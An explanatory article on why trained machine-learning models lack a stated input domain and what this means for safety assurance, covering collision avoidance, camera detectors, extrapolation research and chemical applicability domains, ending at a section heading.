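# Undefined input domains of learned models and what they mean for safety assurance

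## Why a learned model comes without a stated domain

A machine-learning model is a function whose numerical settings a computer has fitted to examples. Engineers use such models to find objects in camera images, to estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly, or to replace decision tables too large to store. The model returns an output for every input of the right format, but its training does not establish for which inputs the output is reliable. This hardly matters in a film recommender, but it makes safety assurance harder for a component that warns a pilot of another aircraft or brakes a car for a pedestrian. Safety assurance means showing with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. It normally starts from a written account of the conditions a component has to cope with, and training a model does not produce one.

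### Functions, partial functions and preconditions

A function assigns exactly one output to each member of a set of inputs, and that set is the function's domain. Squaring is a total function on the real numbers because every real number has a square. The real square root is only a partial function on the same set because negative numbers have no real square root.

There are two ways to make a partial function total: removing the inputs for which it is undefined, or inventing values for them, such as returning 0 as the "root" of every negative number. Inventing values hides the missing cases, so a caller who passes in −4 gets 0 back with no sign that anything went wrong.

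Programmers deal with such gaps through preconditions, which are conditions that must hold before a program runs for its result to be correct. Hoare's 1969 paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave the idea its standard notation, P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. If a program requires nothing of its inputs, P is "true". A teaching note from Aalborg University, *An axiomatic specification of the squareroot function*, gives an example in which the precondition is x ≥ 0 and the postcondition is that the square of the result differs from x by at most 0.000001. Some routines also enforce the precondition themselves. Python's square-root routine, according to the *math* page of the language's documentation, raises an error for the input −1.0 instead of returning a number.

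The postcondition in the Aalborg note involves only the input and the result, so anyone can check an answer by squaring it. An engineer can also work backwards from the postcondition to the precondition. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, rounding error grows with x, and a routine can miss the tolerance of 0.000001 once x reaches about ten billion. The written precondition is therefore slightly too broad for a real computer, but an engineer can find and correct this with pencil and paper.

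### What training produces

A regressor is a model that returns a number, such as a distance; a classifier picks a label from a fixed list. Developers train both from pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an input with its desired output. They choose a formula f with a large set of adjustable numbers θ, the parameters, and a loss ℓ that measures how far an output lies from the desired one. Training then looks for parameters that make the average loss over the n examples small:

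L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The search usually starts from random parameters. In gradient descent, the computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates the loss, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce it, moves each one a little and takes the next batch. Developers keep part of their data out of this process. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual division: a training set to fit the parameters, a validation set to tune settings such as the number of layers, and a test set to assess the finished model.

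Training produces θ, a list of numbers. The sum above runs only over the training examples, so an input unlike any of them contributes nothing to it. Training neither ensures that the output for such an input is right nor marks it as unreliable, and two networks with exactly the same loss can give completely different outputs for it. The test score is an average over more examples of the same sort, so it doesn't provide a condition that someone could check against a new input.

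The model's formula is also defined for every input. A typical network layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector and replaces negative values with zero. Each of these operations works on any list of real numbers of the right length, so a chain of them does too. A classifier then chooses the label with the highest score, and a finite list of scores always has a highest one. In Hoare's notation, one could prove with no precondition that the classifier outputs *some* label. The difficulty is finding a precondition P that guarantees the label is correct.

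In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) tried to recover such a P after training. They use the "weakest precondition" from program verification, which is the most permissive condition on the input that still guarantees a chosen postcondition. They start with a condition on the network's final output and work back through the layers to a condition on each input feature. Because the matrices generally have no exact inverses, they use least-squares approximations. They then count how often validation data violate these conditions and use that count as the threshold for trusting a prediction on new data. Across 29 models and four datasets, the correlation between violations and wrong predictions was 0.88.

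That is a useful warning signal, but it is much weaker than x ≥ 0. The condition at the start concerns the value of the output, not whether the output is true. The threshold comes from data, and the result is a correlation rather than the guarantee that Hoare's P gives. The models were also small by current standards; the one in Ahmed and colleagues' worked example predicts diabetes from eight features of a patient's record.

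### How little the input format settles

The input format, the set of everything the model will accept, is too broad to serve as the domain. A square-root routine whose format is "a number" accepts −4, which has no real square root. Image formats are far broader. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common and rather small size, holds 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. With 8 bits, or 256 possibilities, per value, there are 256^150,528 different images, which is more than 10^362,000. A classifier built for this format will label any of them, although a training set of a billion photographs would contain only 10^9.

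Nearly all of those arrays look like the static on an untuned television, but the format does not separate static from photographs, and the photographs alone are too many to list. Shifting any selection of one picture's values by a single brightness level can produce more than 10^45,000 near-copies, which no viewer could tell apart. X-rays, cartoons, upside-down streets and views through a cracked lens also have the right format for a model trained on ordinary street scenes.

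### A collision-avoidance network and a camera

How much this matters depends on the inputs. VerticalCAS is an open-source research system loosely modelled on an early version of the ACAS X family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. It advises a pilot to climb, descend or do neither to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. To build it, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, divided the possible encounters into about 36 million discrete states and used dynamic programming to compute a table of scores for each of nine advisories in every state. Because avionics hardware has little memory, they then trained neural networks to reproduce the scores.

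The system takes five inputs. In the version that Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, use, these are:

- the intruder's relative altitude, within 1,500 ft above or below;
- the vertical rate of the pilot's own aircraft, within 3,200 ft per minute up or down;
- the vertical rate of the intruder, within the same limits;
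- the time to the closest approach, from 0 to 60 seconds;
- the previous advisory, one of nine.

People set these limits each time, based on what they knew about aircraft and what they wanted to study. Julian and Kochenderfer had allowed 8,000 ft, 6,000 ft per minute and 40 seconds, while *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) uses 3,000 ft, 2,500 ft per minute and 40 seconds for a system of the same name. The trained networks contain no record of the limits. If a network is given a relative altitude of 50,000 ft, it still computes nine scores, one of which is the highest.

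Still, the gap is easy to close for VerticalCAS, since a few lines of ordinary code can check five numbers against their limits. The table also supplies the correct answers, so a network's accuracy can be measured against it. One compressed version by Julian and Kochenderfer cut the storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB and gave the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained a network for each previous advisory on all 4,053,465 grid points of the remaining four inputs. They then compared each network with the table at every point and stored the table's answer wherever the network was wrong, so the combination is correct at every grid point. They describe the problem as compressing a known function, not generalising from a sample, which is why they could use the same data for training and testing.

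A camera-based detector of people has neither advantage. It takes a frame from a camera, such as one on a vehicle, and returns a box around each person it finds, usually with a confidence score. Human annotators supply the correct answers for training. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), someone places a box around every object in every training image and assigns it a class, and a missing or badly placed box can damage performance. No table lists the right answer for the next frame, and no calculation on the pixels can check the boxes the way squaring checks a square root, because whether the boxes are right depends on who was in front of the camera.

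The inputs are as hard to describe as to enumerate. A list of the ways people appear in pictures (walking, crouching, half hidden by a parked van, carrying a mattress, reflected in a shop window) has no end. The National Academies call such settings open worlds, in which new kinds of object turn up even while the system operates under its intended conditions. If a frame is unreadable, the detector may well return an empty list, the same output it should return for an empty street, so the failure can go unnoticed.

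### What safety assurance asks for

Engineers assess a safety-critical system in a fairly settled order. According to the National Academies, they identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, devise safeguards, write safety requirements, and design the system to meet them. They then check whether they built the system to its specification (verification) and whether it suits its purpose (validation). In many industries, the results go into a safety case, which Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, defines as a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe" in a particular context. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the inquiries that followed disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

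The context in Kelly's definition matters because almost anything is unsafe when used in the wrong way. As an example, he asks the reader to try arguing that a house-brick is safe. A safety case must therefore clearly define where its argument applies.

For a vehicle with a camera, engineers can still name the hazard (the vehicle hits a pedestrian) and describe the intended surroundings in words, such as daytime driving on certain roads in dry weather. In automated driving, this written description is called an operational design domain. The requirement on the detector itself is harder to write. It should have the form "for every input that satisfies P, the output satisfies R", but "dry weather" is a condition on the world, the detector receives pixels, and nobody has a P in terms of pixels. Mattioli and colleagues make the same point about design in general. Ideally, a component should have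 a clear input domain and a clear relation between inputs and outputs, but for learned components the environment is often too complex for a clear input domain, and examples replace the stated relation.

Without a stated domain, a tester verifying a model can run 100,000 images and count the errors, but cannot say what those images are a sample of or which inputs remain untested. The National Academies treat the data as the specification of what the component should do, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples should get an output between theirs. This assumption is at least meaningful for altitudes and vertical rates, but much less clearly so for images, because averaging two street photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure,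 which no camera in normal use would produce.

In practice, this part of the argument often stays unwritten. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) catalogues the assumptions behind published guarantees for cyber-physical systems (machines under computer control). Assumptions about how the analysts simplified the system were the most common, followed by assumptions that their model of it was valid. Explicit assumptions about sensing were scarce, even where the guarantee depended directly on measurement quality, and those about neural networks were rare.

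Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on finding runways in images taken during landing, observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that people usually turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the operational domain well. VerticalCAS is an exception, since its designers had a complete table and wanted to save memory. The observation does hold for the camera. Anyone who could write down, in terms of pixel values, which frames show a pedestrian in adequate light would already have written most of the detector and would have had little reason to train one. The missing precondition therefore seems less like an oversight that more careful engineers could fix.

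## What the domain of validity of a trained model could mean

A model's domain of validity is the set of inputs on which someone may rely on its output for a stated purpose. The missing precondition would specify this set. People often use "valid", "in-domain" or "in-scope" to refer to some other set of inputs, and these sets can differ widely for the same model.

### Four sets of inputs

Write f for the trained model and g for the function that gives the right output for each input. Four sets then need separate names:

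- The input format X is, as before, everything that the model will accept.
- The intended inputs A are the members of X that the model has to handle in its job.
- The support S of the training distribution contains the inputs that the process behind the training data can produce. Formally, x belongs to S if every neighbourhood of x, however small, has a probability greater than zero.
- The region of acceptable error R contains the inputs on which the model's error stays within a tolerance ε, so R = {x in X : |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε}. For a classifier, the condition is that the label is right.

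The support S is larger than the training set. If a car films the streets of Lyon every weekday morning, the training set contains the frames it recorded, while S also contains the frames it could have recorded but didn't. The intended inputs depend on what job someone decided the model should do, and S depends on how someone collected the data, so neither has to contain the other. Only R depends on the model's parameters.

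Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the safety requirement on a learned system as a contract: for every input i, if i meets the assumptions A, then the output for i meets the guarantees G. The contract has the same form as a Hoare triple, and it holds exactly when A lies inside R, the set of inputs whose outputs meet G. The support of the data distribution is not part of the contract, but it matters because the evidence about the model comes from there. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) distinguishes "in-domain" inputs, which fit a component's defined input space, from "in-distribution" ones. The surrounding system has to ensure that the component receives only inputs that are both.

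### x squared with a gap in the data

A small constructed example shows how far the sets can drift apart. The right output is g(x) = x², and the model's job is to return it for any x from 0 to 1 with an error of at most 0.1. All the training data, however, come from [0, 0.1] and [0.9, 1]. The model joins the points at x = 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 by straight lines and extends the two end pieces forever:

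f(x) = 0.1x for x ≤ 0.1

f(x) = x − 0.09 for 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.9

f(x) = 1.9x − 0.9 for x ≥ 0.9

A straight line through the points of x² at a and b differs from the curve by |(x − a)(x − b)|. Within the two data intervals the error never exceeds 0.0025, a fortieth of the tolerance. In the gap the error is (x − 0.1)(0.9 − x), which rises past 0.1 at about x = 0.255, peaks at 0.16 in the middle and falls back to 0.1 at about x = 0.745. Outside the data, the error reaches 0.1 at about x = −0.27 on the left and x = 1.27 on the right. R is therefore about [−0.27, 0.255] together with [0.745, 1.27].

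The inputs where the model is accurate match neither the training inputs nor the interval they span. Someone who trusts the model anywhere between its lowest and highest training inputs will accept x = 0.5, where the error is 0.16, and reject x = 1.2, where it is only 0.06. Further out, the model does fail. At x = 2 it predicts 2.9, but the true value is 4.

In a test on fresh data from the training intervals, every output would be within tolerance. If the inputs in operation were spread evenly over [0, 1], only 51% of the outputs would be. The statistical version of Burton's contract weights each intended input by how often it occurs in operation, and requires the weighted share of inputs that meet the guarantee to reach a set threshold. But Burton concedes that for complex systems such as automated driving, these weights "can never be perfectly characterized".

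R depends on the tolerance as much as on the data. At a tolerance of 0.01, R shrinks to about [−0.06, 0.11] and [0.89, 1.06], close to the training intervals. At 0.16, it becomes a single interval from about −0.35 to 1.35. A model's domain of validity is therefore defined only once we specify how large an error its use can tolerate.

One extra training point at x = 0.5 would split the gap into two pieces with errors of at most 0.04, bringing all of [0, 1] within tolerance, but the prediction at x = 2 would stay at 2.9. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for straight-line pieces, which is that the error over a gap of width h grows with h² and with the curvature of the target. It also states that with d input variables, the number of pieces needed for an error of ε grows like ε^(−d/2), which is exponential in d. Splitting each variable's range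 into two parts makes 16 cells for the four continuous inputs of VerticalCAS, and 2^150,528 cells for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Real photographs occupy only a very small part of that space, so this is a worst case, but it explains why nobody tries to close the gaps in image data with a grid of training points.

### Who could know each set, and when

| Set | In the example | Who could know it | When |
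|---|---|---|---|
| Input format X | all real numbers | anyone who has the model's code | before training |
| Intended inputs A | [0, 1] | whoever decides on the model's job | before training |
| Support S | [0, 0.1] and [0.9, 1] | whoever controls how the data arise; others can only estimate it | during data collection |
| Region of acceptable error R | about [−0.27, 0.255] and [0.745, 1.27] | whoever knows the right output for every input | after training, and afresh after each retraining |

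Someone who generates data by simulation can choose the support, while everyone else has a finite sample and some knowledge of how it was produced. Even with synthetic data, the support can differ from the intended inputs, as Dario and colleagues found with their runway detector. They specified the positions and attitudes an aircraft may have during landing, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the track and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. When they checked the 12,212 synthetic training images of LARD, a dataset made for this task, only 64% fell within those ranges. They removed the rest before training, which they could not have done without position data for each image.

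The region of acceptable error is the set safety engineers would most like to know, and it is the hardest to determine. Dario and colleagues call it the "model scope" and describe it as purely theoretical, because finding it requires both the right answer and the model's answer for every possible input. VerticalCAS is again an exception, because its complete table let Christensen and colleagues list every failure before anyone used the system. For a camera, people learn about this region one labelled frame at a time, and in operation often after the vehicle has acted on the output.

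For some inputs, it is unclear whether g is defined. A camera that has just entered an unlit tunnel may return a frame of zeros whether the road is empty or has a person on it, so the frame alone does not determine the correct label. We can only ask how often a given label would be correct for that frame, so R must be defined in terms of probabilities.

A developer also cannot work out R from the model and the data. Suppose the true function g in the example equals x² on the two data intervals but follows the line x − 0.09 between them. The data and the model are unchanged, but the model's error in the gap is now zero and R is the unbroken interval from −0.27 to 1.27. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to measure in the gap or use outside knowledge. For example, if the developer knows from the physics of the problem that the second derivative of g never exceeds 2 in size, then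 the error of each line is at most |(x − a)(x − b)| for any such g. The developer can then confirm all of the original R without another measurement.

The most workable meaning of "domain of validity" is therefore a set that someone has good grounds to place inside both A and R. This is a person's claim, based on data and on assumptions about what happens between and beyond the data points. Defining the domain as A alone would only record what people want from the model, and defining it as S would describe the data. R is the right target, but it cannot be determined for inputs such as camera images.

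### How networks behave far from their data

Many neural networks behave much like the straight-line model. One common operation in them is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. A network whose only nonlinear operation is ReLU divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant in each. The outermost regions extend without limit, so their formulas still apply however far out an input lies.

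*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows what this means for classifiers. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually enters one of the outer regions and stays there, and from then on the score of each class changes linearly with α. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. Classifiers usually turn scores into confidences with the softmax formula, which divides e^score for one class by the sum of e^score over all classes, so the growing gap pushes the top confidence towards 100%. With two classes whose scores are 2α and α, the top confidence is 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10.

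The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues note. They also show that the effect comes from the type of network. In a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples, the confidences even out across the classes as the input moves away from those examples.

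Their argument leaves open how far out the straight-line behaviour begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) took up that question in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, defining extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting where the network is infinitely wide and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the predictions of such a network approach a straight line, and the deviation in slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became nearly straight almost immediately outside the training range, where fitted straight lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

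These networks therefore cannot extrapolate a quadratic, cosine or square root function, but they can extrapolate a linear one if the training data extend from the origin in every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input variable constant in the training data, or allowed some variables only positive values, the networks failed to extrapolate even linear functions correctly. They compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. The theorem covers only extrapolation outward from the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) studies the reverse case, with the training data infinitely far away and the test input near the origin, and finds that the idealised network extrapolates quadratically.

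In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that with images and text, predictions instead drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a regressor trained with squared loss, this is the average output, and for a classifier, it is the class frequencies of the training set. They measured unfamiliarity by how well a small model, trained for the purpose, could tell test data from training data. The trend held across eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers.

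Kang and colleagues also offer a mechanism for this drift. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers because they lined up less well with the directions that those layers' weights act on. The biases, which are fixed offsets in each layer, then dominated the output, and the biases alone gave nearly the best constant guess. The drift did not appear in some cases, including adversarial inputs (inputs deliberately altered to fool the model), and the researchers say they cannot yet characterise when it can be relied on.

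Whether such a drift is safe depends on the constant the model drifts toward. In one experiment, a model predicted the reward for each possible action, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is a reward of −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstained more often as the images degraded. An ordinary classifier trained for the same task almost never abstained. A pedestrian classifier could do even worse, because if 95% of its training frames contain no pedestrians, its constant is 95% confidence that the road is clear.

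### How far the results conflict

Hein and colleagues found that classifiers grow certain far from the data, while Kang and colleagues found that they fall back on base rates. Both findings can hold because their conditions hardly overlap. Hein and colleagues multiply an input without limit. Kang and colleagues tested sketches, rotated digits, noisy photographs and product reviews, and their theoretical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1. Neither theorem covers a photograph of a street in fog, which is not a clear photograph multiplied by a large number.

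Rocha and colleagues argue instead that outputs grow without limit only in regressors with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. A softmax output cannot do this because it must stay between 0 and 1. This helps reconcile Kang's regression results with Xu's, but it cannot resolve the difference over classifiers, because 100% confidence and a base rate both fall within the softmax bounds.

Normalisation changes how a network extrapolates. A layer norm subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so that the overall size of the signal no longer matters. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that an infinitely wide network with a single layer norm keeps its expected output within a fixed bound for every input, however far from the training data. They also show that some training sets make the outputs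 of ReLU networks without a layer norm grow without limit. Such training sets become very unlikely when the inputs have many dimensions, which may partly explain why Kang and colleagues did not see runaway outputs.

Ziomek and colleagues also saw the effect in practice when they trained small networks to predict a structural measure of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. On the smaller proteins, networks with and without layer norm explained between 58% and 60% of the variation. On the larger proteins, networks with layer norm explained 50%, while those without it explained 31%.

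Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded output can still be wrong. In the x² example, a model that levelled off at 1 to the right of the data would have an error of 3 at x = 2, compared with 1.1 for the straight line, and its error would exceed the tolerance at x = 1.05 instead of 1.27. The guarantee also depends on how training goes. They show that a network with a layer norm can have parameter settings that reach the lowest possible training loss but still produce outputs that grow without limit.

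Rocha and colleagues' experiments show that a model's behaviour outside its training interval can depend heavily on details a developer may hardly think about. They fitted small networks to x² on [−3, 3] with three different activation functions (the curved or kinked step between layers), and all three fitted the training interval almost perfectly. Outside it, the ReLU network continued at its final slope of about 6. The sigmoid network, whose activation function flattens out at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. It kept growing on both sides, although a single GELU unit flattens on one, and at x = 200 it returned about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

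From this, Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises beyond its data only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated them. For example, a ReLU network continues |x| correctly because it can represent that function exactly and the data contain the corner. This is a convincing test of whether a model will be right at any distance from its data, but it is too strict when the model only has to be right within a stated tolerance. The straight-line model never has the structure of x², yet it stays within 0.1 of it for some distance past the last data point. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for images, where a network trained on handwritten digits read the printed digits 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well and the others poorly. All of the printed digits came from outside the training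 data, so a user could not have worked out from that fact alone which readings to trust.

### Why good test scores do not choose the continuation

Tests inside the training range cannot, in general, identify which network continues correctly outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any such range, infinitely many processes agree arbitrarily closely within it but differ outside it. The paper also bounds how reliably any method can choose between two candidate processes, given their root-mean-square difference ε within the range and n measurements with noise of standard deviation σ. When the true process is the one the method identifies less reliably, the method is right with a probability of at most Φ(√n · ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 0.2,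 that is 60%, little better than chance. More measurements make any given pair easier to tell apart, but there are always other pairs that differ by less.

One example from Aguilar and colleagues uses x² again, this time against 4^(x−1). The two functions are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 one is 100 and the other 262,144. A network trained on noisy samples of x² from [1, 2] had an error of 1.2% inside that range and 85% on [2, 10]. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns any power law into a straight line, and ordinary linear regression on the data transformed this way had errors of 1.0% inside the range and 3.2% outside. With the logarithm of the output only, which suits an exponential, the errors were 3.2% inside and more than 9,999% outside. A careful tester might have chosen the right regression here from the errors inside the training range,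 but could not have told from them how much the two would differ outside it.

The regression worked because the modeller assumed a form for the answer. The other remedy is to collect data at a new input. At x = 3 the candidates give 9 and 16, so with noise of 0.2 a single measurement there would be enough to choose between them.

### Whether larger pretraining removes the problem

Most of these experiments involve small networks and narrow data. Developers now usually start from a model pretrained on a huge and varied dataset, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on data for their own task. One objection is therefore that if the pretraining data contain nearly everything a camera could ever see, hardly any input lies outside the support and the question of extrapolation matters much less.

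There is evidence that variety in training can help a model generalize beyond the range of tasks it was trained on. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes transformers that learned to work out a linear function from a few examples in their prompt. During pretraining they saw functions from only part of the sphere of possible ones, measured by an angle that reaches 180 degrees when the part covers the whole sphere. When the angle was about 120 degrees or more, the transformers did well on functions from anywhere on the sphere. The experimenters could check that 120 degrees was enough because they had a complete description of the possible tasks, which nobody has for street scenes.

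CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions from the web, was famous for recognising objects in sketches and paintings as well as in photographs. Much of this apparent generalisation came from having such pictures in its training data, as Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They sorted about 200 million web images by style and trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural photographs only. On test sets they had cleaned to contain only sketches, paintings and similar images, this model was right 17.8% of the time. A model trained on an equally large random sample of web images, which included such pictures, was right 39.6% of the time. The two models scored about the same on photographs.

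The photographs-only model still did far better than guessing, so it had learned something that carries over. But when Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced 13 million of its photographs with drawings and similar images, the score rose to 40.8%. The shortfall stayed about the same from 4 million training images to 57 million. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the trend might change at a larger scale. This is hard to test because a model trained on most of the web has probably seen every style a tester can think of. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) had to make CLIP forget some styles first to test it on something truly new.

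Widening the support also does not fix errors that come from misleading correlations in the training data. If 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a model may learn to go by the setting and mislabel a dog on a sofa, even though such pictures lie well within the support. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes this kind of failure from failures of extrapolation and finds that pretraining helps only with the latter. It compares 55 pretrained models with 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. On sketches, some of the pretrained models did much better than their accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict. On a new set of photographs that closely resemble the originals, the largest gain over the predicted accuracy was 1.8%, even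 though one of the models had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion captioned images. So R might not cover all of A even if S did.

Pretraining also builds in assumptions that can be wrong for the task. Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, a stretch of a sine wave, and it continued the wave with an error of 8.9%. They then gave it values from a polynomial that nearly matches the sine over that stretch but diverges sharply beyond it. TimesFM again continued with a wave, with an error of 99.8%. A user who saw only the first result would have thought the model was good at extrapolation.

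### When the developer does not hold the pretraining data

Many developers start from a model whose maker has not published what it was trained on. A theorem by Cohen-Wang and colleagues shows why this matters for logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs. If the fine-tuning examples all lie in some subspace of the input space, gradient descent ends at weights with two parts. The fine-tuning data completely determine one part, while the other, at right angles to the data, keeps the value it had before fine-tuning.

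An example with two inputs shows why. If the second input is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never affects the loss, so training never changes it. If that input represents darkness and all the fine-tuning photographs show daylight, the model's response to darkness comes entirely from pretraining. Fine-tuning a deep network changes many layers at once, and no proof of this kind covers it, but the experiments on sketches and photographs fit the same pattern.

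The model's behaviour outside the fine-tuning data therefore depends on a dataset that the developer cannot inspect. The true support combines both datasets, so a description based only on the fine-tuning data is incomplete. Dario and colleagues, for example, fine-tune a pretrained detector on 6,410 runway images and define "in-distribution" by their own training data. That is reasonable for illustrating different kinds of monitor, but in a safety argument it would leave open why the detector does well or badly on an image unlike those 6,410.

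A developer without the pretraining data can still measure a detector's errors on labelled images of runways in rain, but has less basis for extending the results to conditions nobody tested. A good score in rain is little reason to trust the detector in snow if it copes because its pretraining included thousands of rainy airfields, and a much better reason if it copes because it has learned to disregard the weather. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could tell such cases apart for CLIP because they had the images and could remove the drawings. A developer with only the finished weights cannot run that experiment.

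## Regions of validity computed from data

A developer who cannot determine where a model's error is acceptable can still draw a boundary around the training inputs and trust the model only inside it. Chemical regulators have asked for such a boundary since 2004, so chemists have long experience of how well this works.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from numbers that describe the molecule. These numbers, called descriptors, include molecular weight and log Kow, which compares how readily the chemical dissolves in octanol (an oily alcohol) and in water. Regulators use these models when they have too few test results for a substance.

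In its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists five items that should accompany a model used for this purpose. The third is "a defined domain of applicability". According to an explanatory note, the domain is needed because these models simplify chemistry, so each one can be reliable only for some structures, properties and mechanisms of action.

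The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship [(Q)SAR] Models* (2007) illustrates the idea with alcohols. Suppose a chemist knows the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, and fits a straight line relating the effect to molecular weight. Pentanol is in the domain because it has the same kind of structure and a weight between butanol's and hexanol's. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside.

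Regulators now check each prediction as well as each model. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), an assessor should normally disregard a prediction for a substance clearly outside the model's domain. The framework does not prescribe how to compute the domain. It also notes that a narrower domain generally gives better performance. A developer can therefore raise a model's reported accuracy by narrowing its domain, without changing the model.

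### Leverage, worked through for five alcohols

One common way to compute the domain uses a quantity from linear regression called leverage:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x is the list of descriptors of the new chemical, with a 1 in front for the constant term, and X is a table with one such row for each of the n training chemicals. Leverage grows with distance from the centre of the training data. With a single descriptor c, whose training average is c̄, the formula becomes

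h = 1/n + (c − c̄)² / Σᵢ(cᵢ − c̄)²

The usual warning threshold for leverage is 3p/n, where p is the number of descriptors plus one and n is the number of training chemicals. The leverages of the training chemicals add up to p, so the threshold is three times their average.

For the alcohols, the number of carbon atoms can replace molecular weight, because each extra carbon adds the same weight and leverage does not depend on the units. The five training alcohols have 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 carbons. Their average is 4.4, and the squared deviations add up to 17.2. Pentanol, with 5 carbons, has a leverage of 0.2 + 0.36/17.2 = 0.22. Methanol has 0.87 and octanol 0.95. The threshold is 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, so all three are inside, although methanol and octanol are outside the range of the training data. Nonanol, with 9 carbons and a leverage of 1.43, is the lightest alcohol to exceed the threshold.

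The OECD's 2007 guidance describes a model trained on 86 chemicals that predicts toxicity to the fathead minnow from log Kow alone. Its leverage threshold is 6/86, or 0.07, which six of the training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals exceed. With one descriptor, the number of training chemicals cancels out, and the threshold always falls √5, or about 2.24, standard deviations from the descriptor's training average.

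If the true relationship is linear and the measurement noise has variance σ², the noise gives the prediction at x a variance of σ²h, where h is the leverage. But the formula for h doesn't include the measured toxicities, so leverage can't be used to check whether the relationship is linear or where it stops being linear. In the x² example, leverage is lowest at 0.5, where the error in the gap is greatest.

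The 2007 guidance gives chemical examples of the same problem. Acrolein, the first member of a series of aldehydes, is considerably more toxic than the trend in the rest of the series predicts. A halogen atom on a plain hydrocarbon chain does not change how the chemical harms fish, but next to the carbonyl group of an ester it makes the molecule react with large biological molecules, and toxicity rises sharply. The guidance therefore warns that a chemical with low leverage can be outside the domain, and that a prediction inside the domain can be wrong. Even so, *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* (2026) uses the same formula and threshold, and treats the model's predictions as reliable for any compound at or below the threshold.

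### Boxes, hulls, neighbours and densities

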